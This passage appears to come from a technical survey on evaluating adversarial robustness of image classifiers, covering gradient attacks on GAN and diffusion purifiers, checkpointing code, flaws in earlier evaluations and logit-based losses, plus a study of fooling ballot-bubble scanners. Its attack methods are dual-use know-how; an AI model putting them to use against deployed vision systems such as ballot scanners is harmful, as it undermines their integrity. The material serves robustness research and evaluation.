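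BPDA probably did better against PixelDefend than against Defense-GAN because PixelDefend has to stay close to its input. It can change a pixel value by at most 16 levels, whereas Defense-GAN can return any image its generator can produce. This suggests trying BPDA first when a purifier's output must stay close to its input, and a latent search first when the output comes from a differentiable generator.

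### Images outside the generator's range

A latent search also needs generated images close to the input. Suppose the nearest one is at distance $\rho$ and the generator's range is roughly flat around it. With an $\ell_2$ budget of $\epsilon$, the attacker can move only $\sqrt{\epsilon^2 - \rho^2}$ from that image within the range. If the budget is 4.0, the attacker can move 3.5 when $\rho$ is 2.0 but only 0.9 when $\rho$ is 3.9, and no generated image is within budget when $\rho$ exceeds 4.0. If the search fails for this reason, the generator was too poor to test the defense, and the resulting accuracy is weak evidence of robustness. If the attacker ignores the budget, the images found are not valid adversarial examples.

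The search can miss adversarial examples even with a good generator, because the attacker's image does not have to lie in the generator's range. An image outside that range but within $\epsilon$ of the original may be projected onto a generated image that is farther than $\epsilon$ from the original.

Jalal and colleagues allow for this by searching over two latent codes at once. Suppose that the original and the attacked image each lie within $\eta$ of the generated image that replaces them (here $\eta$ is a distance, not a step size). By the triangle inequality, the two generated images are at most $2\eta + \epsilon$ apart. The search therefore looks for codes $z$ and $z'$ that solve

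$$\max_{z, z'}\; L\big(f(G(z)), f(G(z'))\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \|G(z) - G(z')\|_2 \le 2\eta + \epsilon,$$

where $L$ measures how much the classifier's two outputs differ. If even the worst pair gets similar outputs, no attack within the budget can change the defended model's output by much. This holds even if the projection is imperfect, as long as the replacements stay within $\eta$. To prove it, though, one would have to find the true maximum, and gradient search may miss it.

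Jalal and colleagues call this the overpowered attack because neither image has to be close to a real one. It can therefore find pairs that no real attacker could use. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the complete defense gave both images in every pair the same label. Jalal and colleagues attribute this to the imperfect projection.

### Training on the pairs

Jalal and colleagues also used the pairs to improve adversarial training. They started with an MNIST classifier trained on PGD examples with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.5. They then alternated between one update on 50 pairs, which trained the classifier to give both images in a pair similar outputs, and five passes of ordinary adversarial training. After about ten rounds, they compared the classifier's accuracy under 100 steps of PGD with that of a classifier trained on PGD examples alone and one trained with TRADES, another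 form of adversarial training.

| Training | Budget 1.5 | Budget 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD examples | 89.87% | 75.90% |
| TRADES | 91.82% | 68.86% |
| PGD examples and generated pairs | 96.25% | 95.16% |

Jalal and colleagues suggest that the pairs push the classifier out of a poor local optimum, since ordinary adversarial training had reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images but only about 90% on test images. But the last row is suspicious, because raising the budget by two thirds lowered this classifier's accuracy by only 1.1 points, compared with 14 and 23 points for the others, although all three had trained with a budget of 1.5. According to Athalye and colleagues, accuracy that barely falls as the budget grows is one sign of gradient masking. PGD is also the only attack in this comparison, so the figures are weak evidence of robustness.

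## Computing gradients through diffusion purifiers

A latent search works only if the attacker can generate images that the purifier leaves unchanged. Purifiers built on diffusion models add random noise to every input and change every image at least slightly, so attackers have had to differentiate through them instead. The main obstacle is that this calculation needs more memory than a graphics processor (GPU) has.

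A diffusion model is a network that has learned to predict the noise in a noisy image. It generates pictures by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. A purifier starts instead from the input image with a moderate amount of noise added. The best-known example is DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022. It first mixes the input $x$ with random noise $\varepsilon$,

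$$x_n = \sqrt{1-s}\;x + \sqrt{s}\;\varepsilon,$$

and then takes $n$ denoising steps,

$$x_{i-1} = D_i(x_i) + \sigma_i\,\varepsilon_i, \qquad i = n, \dots, 1.$$

$D_i$ removes some of the noise that the network predicts, and $\sigma_i \varepsilon_i$ adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. The classifier then receives $x_0$.

On CIFAR-10, DiffPure uses 100 steps and $s \approx 0.10$. This gives the initial noise a standard deviation of about 41 brightness levels, while the attacker can usually change each pixel by at most 8. The noise is supposed to drown out the perturbation, and the denoising steps should restore a natural picture of the same object, but too much noise also erases the object. Lee and Kim (2023) varied the noise from 30 to 300 steps in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*. Clean accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased, while robust accuracy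 peaked at about 200 steps.

GDMP, another purifier from 2022, runs four rounds of 36 steps each. At every step it also pulls the image towards the input, which helps preserve the content. This pull is called guidance. MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input only for guidance.

### Why the exact gradient runs out of memory

The fresh noise does not depend on the input, so it drops out of the derivative. The chain rule gives

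$$\nabla_x L = \sqrt{1-s}\; J_n^{\top} \cdots J_2^{\top} J_1^{\top}\, \nabla_{x_0} L,$$

where $J_i$ is the Jacobian of $D_i$ at $x_i$. Backpropagation can compute this product, but it needs the intermediate results of every layer it passes through. Each denoising step runs a network with tens of layers, so 100 steps amount to thousands of layers, and the memory required grows in proportion to the number of steps. Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 steps on a GPU with 40 GB.

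Early evaluations therefore used gradients that were easier to compute. Many used BPDA with the identity, which replaces the whole product of Jacobians with $I$. This needs almost no extra memory, but the identity is a poor approximation of a process that adds noise to an image and then regenerates the image from the noisy version.

DiffPure's original evaluation used the adjoint method, which treats denoising as continuous motion, $dx/dt = f(x,t)$. The gradient $a(t)$ of the loss with respect to the image at time $t$ then follows its own equation,

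$$\frac{da}{dt} = -\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right)^{\top} a.$$

A numerical solver runs both equations backwards from the finished image. It reconstructs the intermediate images instead of storing them, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps.

The reconstruction would be exact with infinitely small steps, but a real solver takes finite steps, which introduce errors that accumulate. For example, if a forward step shrinks a value by 10%, from 1 to 0.9, the backward step adds 10% of the current value and arrives at 0.99 instead of 1. After 100 steps in each direction, the solver recovers only $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ of the original value, so the attacker evaluates the network's derivatives at the wrong images.

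Lee and Kim proposed backpropagating through a shortened process instead. A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so the attacker builds a purifier with 20 steps rather than 100, backpropagates through it, and tests the finished image on the real purifier. The gradient is exact for the shortened purifier but only approximates the real one's. Unlike BPDA, this attack also uses the substitute on the forward pass. Using a substitute there had failed against PixelDefend and thermometer encoding, but the shortened purifier produces images much like those of the original.

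### What better gradients did to published results

Lee and Kim tested this on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. For the diffusion purifiers, they used 512 fixed test images and 200 steps of PGD, averaged the gradient over 20 random draws per step, and repeated each experiment five times.

| Defense | Earlier gradient | Robust accuracy | Lee and Kim's gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
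| DiffPure | Adjoint method | 74.4% | Shortened process, 20 steps | 46.8% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 75.6% | Shortened process, 6 steps per round | 24.1% |
| ADP | BPDA | 66.9% | Exact | 33.5% |
| DISCO | BPDA | 47.2% | Exact | 0.0% |

ADP is an older purifier that makes at most eight updates. DISCO uses a network instead of diffusion to predict the clean color of each pixel, and ordinary backpropagation through that network is feasible. Its 47.2% was therefore due entirely to the attack approximating a gradient that it could have computed.

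The BPDA attacks ran for only 100 steps, so those rows differ in more than the gradient. A variant of DiffPure that adds no fresh noise while denoising gives a cleaner comparison. It takes ten steps, few enough for exact backpropagation. PGD left 70.5% accuracy with the adjoint method and 36.0% with the exact gradient. Gradients from a shortened four-step process were almost as effective, leaving 36.4%.

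Using fewer denoising steps in the attack weakens it more when the steps are random. The standard DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 46.8% when the attack used 20 steps, 50.1% with 10 and 62.9% with 4.

Weak gradients can also hide which design choices matter. Lee and Kim compared GDMP without guidance, with guidance based on pixel differences, and with guidance based on structural similarity. Under BPDA, all three versions kept between 74% and 76% accuracy. Under PGD through the shortened process, accuracy was 38.4% without guidance, 24.1% with pixel guidance and 6.9% with structural guidance. Guidance made the purifier much easier to attack, probably because it carries the attacker's changes into the output along with the image's content.

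### Recomputing each step

An attacker can also compute the exact gradient of the full purifier with little memory by trading memory for time. This technique, called checkpointing, stores only the image at each step and recomputes the network's internal results when backpropagation needs them:

```python
with torch.no_grad():
    x = a * x_in + b * noise[n]      # a = sqrt(1-s), b = sqrt(s)
    saved = {}
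    for i in range(n, 0, -1):
        saved[i] = x
        x = denoise_step(x, i, noise[i-1])

# Classify x and compute v, the gradient of the loss with respect to x.

for i in range(1, n + 1):
    x_i = saved[i].requires_grad_()
    out = denoise_step(x_i, i, noise[i-1])
    v, = torch.autograd.grad(out, x_i, grad_outputs=v)
grad = a * v
```

Each pass through the last loop reruns one denoising step from its saved image, multiplies the gradient by that step's transposed Jacobian, and frees the memory. A CIFAR-10 image takes up about 12 kilobytes, so 100 saved images take up only about 1.2 megabytes. Each gradient requires one additional run of the purifier. The attacker can verify the code by checking that every rerun step reproduces the next saved image exactly.

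*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) applied this to diffusion purifiers as a "segment-wise forwarding-backwarding algorithm". The algorithm's memory use stayed almost constant up to 1,000 steps, whereas ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory before 30.

Their attack also changes the loss. Kang and colleagues expected the gradient to vanish or explode over such a long chain, so they added a term that acts on the intermediate images directly:

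$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_i\big[w_i\, d(x_i, \tilde{x}_i)\big].$$

Here $\tilde{x}_i$ is the image at noise level $i$ while the purifier adds noise, $x_i$ is the image at the same level during denoising, $d$ is the distance between them, and $w_i$ and $\lambda$ are weights. Increasing this term pushes the reconstruction away from the original.

DiffAttack lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 46.9%, compared with 70.6% under the adjoint method and about 83% under two gradient-free attacks. It lowered a similar purifier's accuracy to 54.7%, compared with 75.0% under BPDA. Because DiffAttack introduced the new loss and the new gradient together, these results do not separate their effects.

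In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) used checkpointing with ordinary PGD and no special loss. With 200 steps and 20 draws per step, DiffPure kept 45.8% accuracy on 512 images, compared with 51.1% under Lee and Kim's shortened process with the same classifier architecture. Doubling the draws gave 45.6% and doubling the steps gave 46.2%, so the attack had probably converged.

Checkpointing saves memory but not time. Lee and Kim estimated that one experiment with 30 network calls per gradient would take a single high-end GPU almost ten days. At the same rate, the 100 calls in DiffPure would take more than a month, not counting the recomputation that checkpointing requires. This is why most evaluations of diffusion purifiers use a few hundred images.

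### Faults in earlier implementations

Checkpointing gives an exact gradient only if the rerun steps match the original ones. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu reported in *DiffBreak* (2025) that earlier checkpointing code got this wrong in several ways, and they released a corrected version called DiffGrad.

One fault arises when the recomputation rounds the time of each step differently from the original run. A widely used solver library stores these times as PyTorch tensors, while the recomputation may use ordinary Python numbers and so evaluate the network at slightly different times. On one CIFAR-10 image, Kassis and colleagues measured a relative gradient error of 100% for DiffPure's usual 100 steps, and they infer that the faulty gradient was nearly perpendicular to the correct one. The measurement doesn't establish this, because two perpendicular gradients of equal length would have a relative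 error of 141%. If the gradients were equally long, an error of 100% would put them 60 degrees apart, and a step along the faulty one would still raise the loss half as fast as a step along the correct one.

The rerun also has to reuse the same random numbers. This hardly matters in DiffPure, because the noise drops out of the derivative, but in some guided purifiers the guidance depends on the noise. Kassis and colleagues also found that the GPU software sometimes chose a different algorithm for the rerun, which changed the gradient by less than 0.01%.

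Missing guidance gradients are more serious. In a guided purifier, the input affects the result through the noisy starting image and through the guidance, which pulls the image towards the input at every step. Suppose, ignoring the denoising, that each of 36 steps moves a pixel 5% of the way towards its value in the input. The starting image then accounts for $0.95^{36} \approx 16\%$ of the derivative and guidance for the other 84%, which code that differentiates only through the chain of images would miss. Guidance is usually the gradient of a distance, so the attacker has to differentiate that distance a second time to include it.

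Lee and Kim's attack on GDMP must have used informative gradients, although *DiffBreak*, by Kassis and colleagues, calls the gradients in earlier attacks on GDMP essentially meaningless. Lee and Kim cut GDMP's robust accuracy to about 24%. *DiffBreak* says their gradients lacked the part that comes from guidance, but its own attack only lowered accuracy about five points further, to 19.5%, in a comparison that scored one random purification of each input.

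MimicDiffusion's output depends on its input only through guidance, so leaving guidance out of the gradient computation gives the attacker no gradient. The original evaluation reported 92.7% robust accuracy. Kassis and colleagues included the guidance gradients, used 128 draws per step, and measured 25.8% under a majority vote of 128 draws. The change in scoring rule cannot explain the drop, since majority voting usually raises robust accuracy.

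Another complaint is that earlier attacks averaged the gradient over too few draws, typically 10 to 20. Kassis and colleagues found that the gradient's variance kept falling until about 64 draws. Li and colleagues' results suggest that using so few draws made little difference against DiffPure, where going from 20 draws to 40 changed accuracy by 0.2 points.

The last fault is in DiffHammer, a specialized attack on diffusion purifiers. According to Kassis and colleagues, who inspected its code, the attack runs the purifier with small steps but backpropagates as if the steps had been twice as large, using the images produced by the small steps. A correct shortened process would use the large steps in both the forward and backward passes.

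### How much of the fall comes from the scoring

Kassis and colleagues then attacked DiffPure and GDMP on CIFAR-10 with up to 100 steps of AutoAttack and a budget of 8/255. The rows marked "earlier code" come from the DiffHammer paper, which did not report majority votes.

| Attack | DiffPure, worst of 10 | DiffPure, majority of 10 | GDMP, worst of 10 | GDMP, majority of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
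| BPDA | 32.8% | 72.3% | 27.7% | 53.5% |
| Full gradient, earlier code | 36.9% | – | 31.1% | – |
| Full gradient, DiffGrad | 17.2% | 39.5% | 7.0% | 16.8% |
| DiffAttack, earlier code | 33.8% | – | 37.7% | – |
| DiffAttack, DiffGrad | 15.6% | 39.5% | 3.9% | 14.5% |
| DiffHammer, earlier code | 22.7% | – | 27.5% | – |
| DiffHammer, DiffGrad | 10.2% | 38.3% | 7.8% | 25.4% |

The earlier "full" gradient did slightly worse than the identity substitute against both defenses. Different groups ran the two attacks, but an exact gradient should do clearly better than a crude approximation, so this suggests that the earlier code was faulty.

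Worst-of-10 scoring gives much lower accuracy than scoring a single draw under the same kind of attack, mainly because it purifies the image ten times after every attack step and stops at the first error. An image must therefore be classified correctly in up to 1,000 draws, and even a rare random error counts as a success for the attacker. Li and colleagues measured 81.4% accuracy for DiffPure under BPDA, while worst-of-10 scoring gives 32.8% for the same kind of attack.

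The majority-vote columns are better evidence about gradients because a single unlucky draw cannot decide the result. Replacing BPDA with the corrected gradient lowers majority-vote accuracy by 33 points for DiffPure and 37 points for GDMP.

These results come from 256 images, and Kassis and colleagues report no error bars. For a figure near 40%, the sampling error alone is about 6 points in either direction. The differences between BPDA and the exact gradient are far larger than that, but many of the differences between the other attacks are not.

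The improvement over earlier checkpointing code calls for similar caution. Counting an image as robust only if 20 purifications of the finished adversarial image all gave the right label, Kassis and colleagues measured 30.9% robust accuracy for DiffPure, compared with 56.3% in earlier work by Liu and colleagues. But when they scored a single purification, they measured 48.1%, which was no better than Kang and colleagues' 46.9% or Li and colleagues' 45.8%, although their attack had only ten steps. Earlier code evidently varied in quality, and some of it already supported attacks nearly as effective as those using DiffGrad.

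### Why the specialized attacks lost their advantage

With the earlier code, DiffHammer beat the plain full-gradient attack on DiffPure by 14 points. With DiffGrad, the two differed by about one point, or three images, under majority vote. DiffAttack and the plain attack tied. Against GDMP, DiffHammer did 8.6 points worse than the plain attack, and DiffAttack did 2.3 points better. On ImageNet, where Kassis and colleagues used a budget of 4/255 and a vision transformer classifier, DiffAttack reduced accuracy to 42.2% and the plain attack reduced it to 32.8%.

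DiffAttack's extra loss was meant to compensate for gradients that vanish or explode. Li and colleagues' results suggest that neither happens much in these purifiers. They tested a variant that adds no fresh noise in the denoising steps, and its robust accuracy under the exact gradient was 41.2% with 100 steps and 41.4% with one. If the long chain had spoiled the gradient, the 100-step version should have looked more robust.

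One reason may be that each step changes the image only a little, so the step's Jacobian is close to the identity. If every step scales a direction by a factor between 0.99 and 1.01, the product over 100 steps stays between 0.37 and 2.7. When the gradient of the classification loss reaches the input intact, an additional loss term only diverts the search towards distorting the image, which doesn't always change its label.

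DiffHammer instead assumes that some random purification paths are vulnerable and others are not, and tries to keep the invulnerable paths from misdirecting the search. Kassis and colleagues argue that this division isn't fixed, because changing the input can make more paths vulnerable.

They also dismiss the differences between attacks under worst-of-10 scoring as random variation. For DiffPure, though, the gap between DiffHammer's 10.2% and the plain attack's 17.2% is 18 of the 256 images, more than chance would usually produce. DiffHammer may still help an attacker who needs only one draw to be misclassified.

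### Whether the attack steers the purifier

Kassis and colleagues explain their results with a theorem. They claim that a gradient attack targets the diffusion model rather than the classifier, and makes the purifier itself generate adversarial images. Their proof writes the chance of an error as an average over all possible denoising paths,

$$Q(x) = \int P(\text{error} \mid x_0)\; p(\text{path} \mid x)\; d\,\text{path}.$$

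For a given path, the classifier's response $P(\text{error} \mid x_0)$ does not depend on $x$, so the derivative acts only on the path's probability. The proof then shows that ordinary backpropagation, averaged over many draws, estimates this derivative.

The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't show that the attack targets the purifier specifically. In the backpropagation form, the same gradient is the classifier's gradient multiplied by the purifier's Jacobians, so it depends on both. The argument would also hold for a "purifier" that only added noise, $x_0 = x + \varepsilon$, because changing $x$ would still shift the distribution of $x_0$ even with no diffusion model to exploit. The attack changes the images that the purifier network receives and leaves its weights fixed, although the theorem's notation describes it as modifying the weights.

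There is better support for the weaker claim that the purifier does not reliably remove the attacker's perturbation. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker the exact random numbers that the purifier would use. A purifier that adds noise in both phases lost most of its robustness when the attacker knew all the noise, but kept a significant part when the attacker knew only the noise from the first phase. A purifier that adds noise only at the start lost nearly all its robustness once the attacker knew that noise.

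Liu and colleagues conclude that randomness protects these models more than purification does. This protection is real in the usual white-box setting, where an attacker doesn't know the random draws and has to find one perturbation that works for most of them. The average gradient may not point in the best direction for any particular draw. Their conclusion leaves open whether a successful attack makes the purifier add features of another class or exploits small details to which the classifier is sensitive. Showing the purified images to an unrelated classifier could help distinguish the two. If that classifier made the same mistakes, the purifier would be the more likely cause.

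### What majority voting leaves standing

Averaging over many purifications gives a defender some robustness even against attacks that use correct gradients. As the number of votes rose from 10 to 128, DiffPure's accuracy rose from 39.5% to 47.7% and GDMP's from 16.8% to 32.8%, although the attacker also averaged over 128 draws in the larger test. Purifying a small image 128 times took about 27 seconds on a high-end GPU.

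Kassis and colleagues defeated majority voting with a different kind of attack. It passes the image through a chain of blurring filters and optimizes the filters' settings together with a direct change to the pixels. The resulting change is smooth and spreads over neighboring pixels, so random noise hides it less well than it hides changes to isolated pixels. Accuracy fell to between 0% and 3.1% in all ten combinations of purifier and classifier they tested.

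This attack restricts the perceptual distance between the original and altered images, which is measured by comparing a trained network's responses to them. Individual pixels can change by much more than the usual limit of 8/255. The near-zero figures therefore show that diffusion purifiers fail against smooth changes that are hard to see, but they do not refute a claim of 40% or 50% robust accuracy within that limit.

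### Defenses that still claim robustness

Several newer purifiers report gains over DiffPure, and the strength of the evidence depends on the gradient behind it.

| Defense | Dataset and budget | Claimed robust accuracy | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim's eight-round purifier | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.8% | Shortened process |
| ADBM | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47.7% | Exact, by checkpointing |
| NADD | ImageNet, 4/255 | 44.2% | Exact backpropagation, feasible with 29 steps |

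Lee and Kim's own defense has the highest accuracy under attack, 55.8%, but it was also tested the least rigorously. The defense takes 470 denoising steps in eight rounds, while the strongest attack on it backpropagated through a shortened version with seven steps. Shortening DiffPure from 20 steps to four had raised its apparent accuracy by 16 points, so an attack using the exact gradient could well lower the 55.8%.

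ADBM retrains the diffusion model to turn noisy adversarial images back into clean ones. Li and colleagues tested it with the same 200 attack steps and 20 random draws they had used against DiffPure, so its test is stronger. Its accuracy under attack was 47.7%, compared with 42.2% for a DiffPure with equally few purification steps. Each figure has a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the improvement is plausible but modest.

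*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of the three, uses more noise in both phases and a correction that keeps the result at a certain distance from the input. Its reported accuracy under AutoAttack is 44.23%, 2.07 points above the previous best. This implies a previous best of 42.16%, close to the 42.15% that Lee and Kim reported for their eight-round purifier on ImageNet. If that is the baseline, the two figures come from different attacks, because Lee and Kim used PGD. They found AutoAttack much weaker than PGD on DiffPure, with 63.6% accuracy under AutoAttack and 46.8% under PGD.

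This difference likely arises because some attack software stops attacking an image once it is misclassified on one random draw of the purifier, even though most other draws may still classify it correctly. DiffAttack therefore continues the attack past that point. A two-point advantage under AutoAttack could disappear under PGD with enough draws.

Nguyen and colleagues say that their defense does not rely on obfuscated gradients, and using only 29 steps does remove the memory problem. But they also conjecture that more noise helps by misleading attacks that rely on the diffusion model's estimates. If so, that part of the gain would come from noisier gradients, and an attacker could reduce it by averaging over more draws.

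Even the well-tested purifiers are less robust than adversarially trained networks when the attack stays within the budget used in training. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best adversarially trained network in Li and colleagues' comparison kept 70.7% accuracy. When Lee and Kim combined the two approaches by putting a diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained network, its accuracy fell from 69.0% to 58.2%. Purifiers did better against a kind of attack that the networks had not been trained on. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, ADBM kept 63.3% accuracy, while none of the adversarially trained networks kept more than 32.3%.

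## Attacking the logits when the softmax is saturated

When a classifier is so confident that its softmax saturates, the gradient is already zero at the classifier's output, so an exact gradient through a purifier doesn't help. The attacker can avoid this by computing the loss from the logits instead of the probabilities.

### How confidence removes the gradient

Let $z_i$ be the logit of class $i$, $p_i$ its probability and $y$ the true class. The usual loss, called cross-entropy, is

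$$L = -\log p_y = \log \sum_k e^{z_k} - z_y.$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to $z_i$ is $e^{z_i} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$, which is $p_i$ again. Therefore

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} p_i - 1 & \text{if } i = y \\ p_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With two classes and the true class's logit ahead by $d$, both terms have size $1/(1+e^d)$. For large $d$, this shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 each time $d$ grows by 1.

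| Gap $d$ | Exact size of both terms | True class's term in 32-bit arithmetic | Wrong class's term in 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0.12 |
| 10 | $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $-4.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 20 | $2.1 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0 | $2.1 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| 110 | $1.7 \times 10^{-48}$ | 0 | 0 |

The 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1 are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, so at a logit gap of 20, $p_y$ rounds to 1 and $p_y - 1$ is exactly zero. The wrong class's term stays nonzero at larger gaps because floating-point numbers are much closer together near zero than near 1. It rounds to zero beyond a gap of about 104, where it is less than half the smallest positive 32-bit number. Libraries usually compute the softmax and the logarithm together, which avoids taking the logarithm of zero, but the gradient still contains $p_y - 1$.

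### What taking signs can and can't fix

Tiny derivatives don't slow PGD down if it uses only their signs. Tramèr and colleagues found that the original evaluation of the detector that checks an image's response to noise and its distance from a class boundary had left this step out. When a network is confident, the cross-entropy gradient often has a length of $10^{-5}$ or less, so without signs the attack barely changes the image. With a budget of 0.1, the evaluation's version of PGD succeeded on 8.5% of images with cross-entropy and on over 32% with a loss on the logits. The success rates for the two losses usually differ by a few percentage points at most.

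Taking the gradient's sign can't restore a gradient that is exactly zero or correct one that has lost only the true class's term. Suppose the gap between the two logits is 20, and brightening a certain pixel raises the true class's logit at a rate of 3 and the wrong class's at a rate of 1. The exact derivative of the loss is $2.1 \times 10^{-9} \times (1 - 3)$, which is negative, so the attacker should darken the pixel. In 32-bit arithmetic, the true class's contribution disappears, leaving $2.1 \times 10^{-9} \times 1$. This is positive, so the attacker brightens the pixel by a full step, which widens the gap.

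### Losses computed on the logits

The simplest remedy is the margin loss, which Carlini and Wagner introduced in 2016 and used to break defensive distillation, an early defense that inflated the logits. For an attacker who wants any wrong label, it is

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y.$$

This is positive exactly when the model is wrong. Its derivative is 1 for the best wrong class, −1 for the true class and 0 for all others, however confident the model is. Carlini and Wagner wrote it as a quantity to minimize, with a floor:

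$$\max\left(z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i,\; -\kappa\right).$$

With $\kappa = 0$, the loss stops changing as soon as the model misclassifies the input. A larger $\kappa$ makes the attack continue until the wrong class's logit leads by $\kappa$.

The size of the margin still depends on the scale of the logits, which matters to attacks that use more than the gradient's signs. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, the paper that introduced AutoAttack, divide the margin by another difference of logits. Their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss is

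$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_3$ are the classes with the highest and third-highest logits. Adding a constant to every logit cancels out in both differences, and multiplying every logit by a constant cancels out in the ratio. DLR lies between −1 and 0 while the model is right and is positive when it is wrong.

An attacker can also keep the cross-entropy loss and divide the logits by a constant before the softmax. The constant can be the current gap between the two highest logits, as long as the attacker treats that gap as fixed when differentiating.

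Take the logits $(5, 3, 1, 0)$, where the true class comes first, and multiply them all by 100. The model's decision doesn't change.

| Loss | Value before | Value after | Gradient for the four logits before | Gradient after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.149 | 0 | (−0.138, 0.117, 0.016, 0.006) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Margin | −2 | −200 | (−1, 1, 0, 0) | (−1, 1, 0, 0) |
| DLR | −0.5 | −0.5 | (−0.125, 0.25, −0.125, 0) | The same, divided by 100 |
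| Cross-entropy, logits divided by the top gap | 0.461 | 0.461 | (−0.185, 0.116, 0.043, 0.026) | The same, divided by 100 |

The network's last step now multiplies by 100, so backpropagation through it also multiplies the gradient by 100. At the image, the gradients of DLR and rescaled cross-entropy are therefore the same as before, while the margin loss gradient is 100 times as long with the same signs. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) points out that anyone can weaken cross-entropy PGD this way without changing any of the network's decisions, and proposes an attack that rescaling doesn't affect.

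Dividing the logits by too large a number causes a different problem. If the attacker divides $(5, 3, 1, 0)$ by 100, all four probabilities are close to 0.25, and the gradient is proportional to $(-0.743, 0.252, 0.247, 0.244)$. The attack then raises the logits of the three wrong classes almost equally, although it only needs one of them to exceed the correct class's logit.

### Ballots

The ballot study by Mahmood and colleagues shows how much saturation can distort a result even when the model is undefended. They considered a dishonest printer who alters blank bubbles so that a scanner reads them as votes. Small grayscale images of filled and blank bubbles are easy to tell apart, and the networks they trained became extremely confident. The gradient was zero for one image with logits of 49.2 and −48.6, a gap of 97.8, but nonzero for a similar image with a gap of 36.6.

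By the arithmetic above, a gap of 97.8 should give the wrong class a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-43}$. This is a subnormal number, which means it is too small for the ordinary 32-bit format and is stored in a special one. Some software rounds such numbers to zero, which makes the gradient vanish. Without that rounding, the gradient would vanish only when the gap exceeds 104. A nonzero gradient can still be wrong at a gap of 36.6, because the true class's term is already too small for 32-bit arithmetic.

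Mahmood and colleagues attacked 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles with APGD, AutoAttack's version of PGD, which adjusts its own step size. DLR requires at least three classes, so they kept only its numerator, which is the margin loss without the floor. Each cell below gives the robust accuracy under cross-entropy, then under the margin loss.

| Classifier | Training images | Budget 8/255 | Budget 64/255 | Budget 255/255 |
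|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Clear bubbles only | 100% / 100% | 100% / 50.0% | 100% / 0% |
| ResNet-20 | Also ambiguous marks | 30.4% / 0% | 64.5% / 0% | 64.4% / 0% |
| Small three-layer network | Also ambiguous marks | 82.5% / 82.4% | 49.8% / 0% | 50.0% / 0% |
| VGG-16 | Also ambiguous marks | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 45.3% / 0% |
| Linear classifier | Clear bubbles only | 100% / 100% | 13.8% / 13.8% | 0% / 0% |

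With a perturbation budget of 255/255, the attacker can replace a blank bubble with a filled one, so any remaining accuracy reflects a failure of the attack. At that budget, one ResNet-20 kept perfect accuracy when the attack used cross-entropy, while the margin loss reduced every classifier in the study to 0% accuracy.

With two classes, the gradient of cross-entropy is the gradient of the margin multiplied by $1/(1+e^d)$, which is always positive. In exact arithmetic, the two losses would therefore give every pixel the same sign at every step, so the differences in the table should come almost entirely from rounding. The linear classifier never produced a zero gradient on clear bubbles, and its results are identical under both losses.

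Mahmood and colleagues considered starting the attack from a random point within the budget, but saturation was so common that the gradient could still vanish after the first step. They also printed and scanned their adversarial images. At a budget of 16/255, the altered blank bubbles always fooled the linear classifier but never fooled VGG-16 or the small network. This is weak evidence that the two networks are robust, because the scanned images went through a denoiser that they had not included in the attack.

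### Defenses that depended on their last layers

Some defenses create the same problem by adding nonlinear steps after the logits. Tramèr and colleagues give the extreme case of a defense that replaces each logit $u$ with $\log(e^u)$. This is mathematically the identity, but in 32-bit arithmetic $e^u$ overflows to infinity when $u$ exceeds about 89. The protection comes only from this overflow, so it disappears when the attacker removes the step.

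A real defense did something similar by accident. It assigns each class a code word of zeros and ones, trains a separate network to predict each bit, and chooses the class whose code word best fits the predictions. A sigmoid function squeezes each network's output into the range from 0 to 1. The implementation then applied a logarithm and a softmax, and the attack's cross-entropy loss applied another logarithm. The original evaluation reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031, and nearly 40% at 0.5. A budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image the same grey, so accuracy there should be no higher than 10%. The designers nevertheless cited the fall in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence against gradient masking.

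Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoids and the first logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with the margin loss. Accuracy at a perturbation bound of 0.031 fell below 20%. It fell below 5% when they also targeted each of the nine wrong classes separately, repeated the attack five times from random starts, and kept any successful adversarial example found along the way.

Moving the loss to the logits is not always enough. Another defense gives each class a fixed point in the network's feature space and assigns an image to the class whose point is nearest. Its logits are the negative distances, typically near 0 for the chosen class and near −200 for the others. This gap makes the whole cross-entropy gradient vanish. Dividing the logits by a large constant, the known way to recover gradients when attacking defensive distillation, lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%.

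Tramèr and colleagues then dropped the logits and minimized the squared distance from the image's features $g(x)$ to each wrong class's point $\mu_i$ in turn,

$$L_i(x) = \|g(x) - \mu_i\|_2^2.$$

The attack reduced accuracy to below 0.5%. It changed the loss and also tried every class separately, so we can't tell how much each change contributed, or whether PGD with the margin loss would have done as well.
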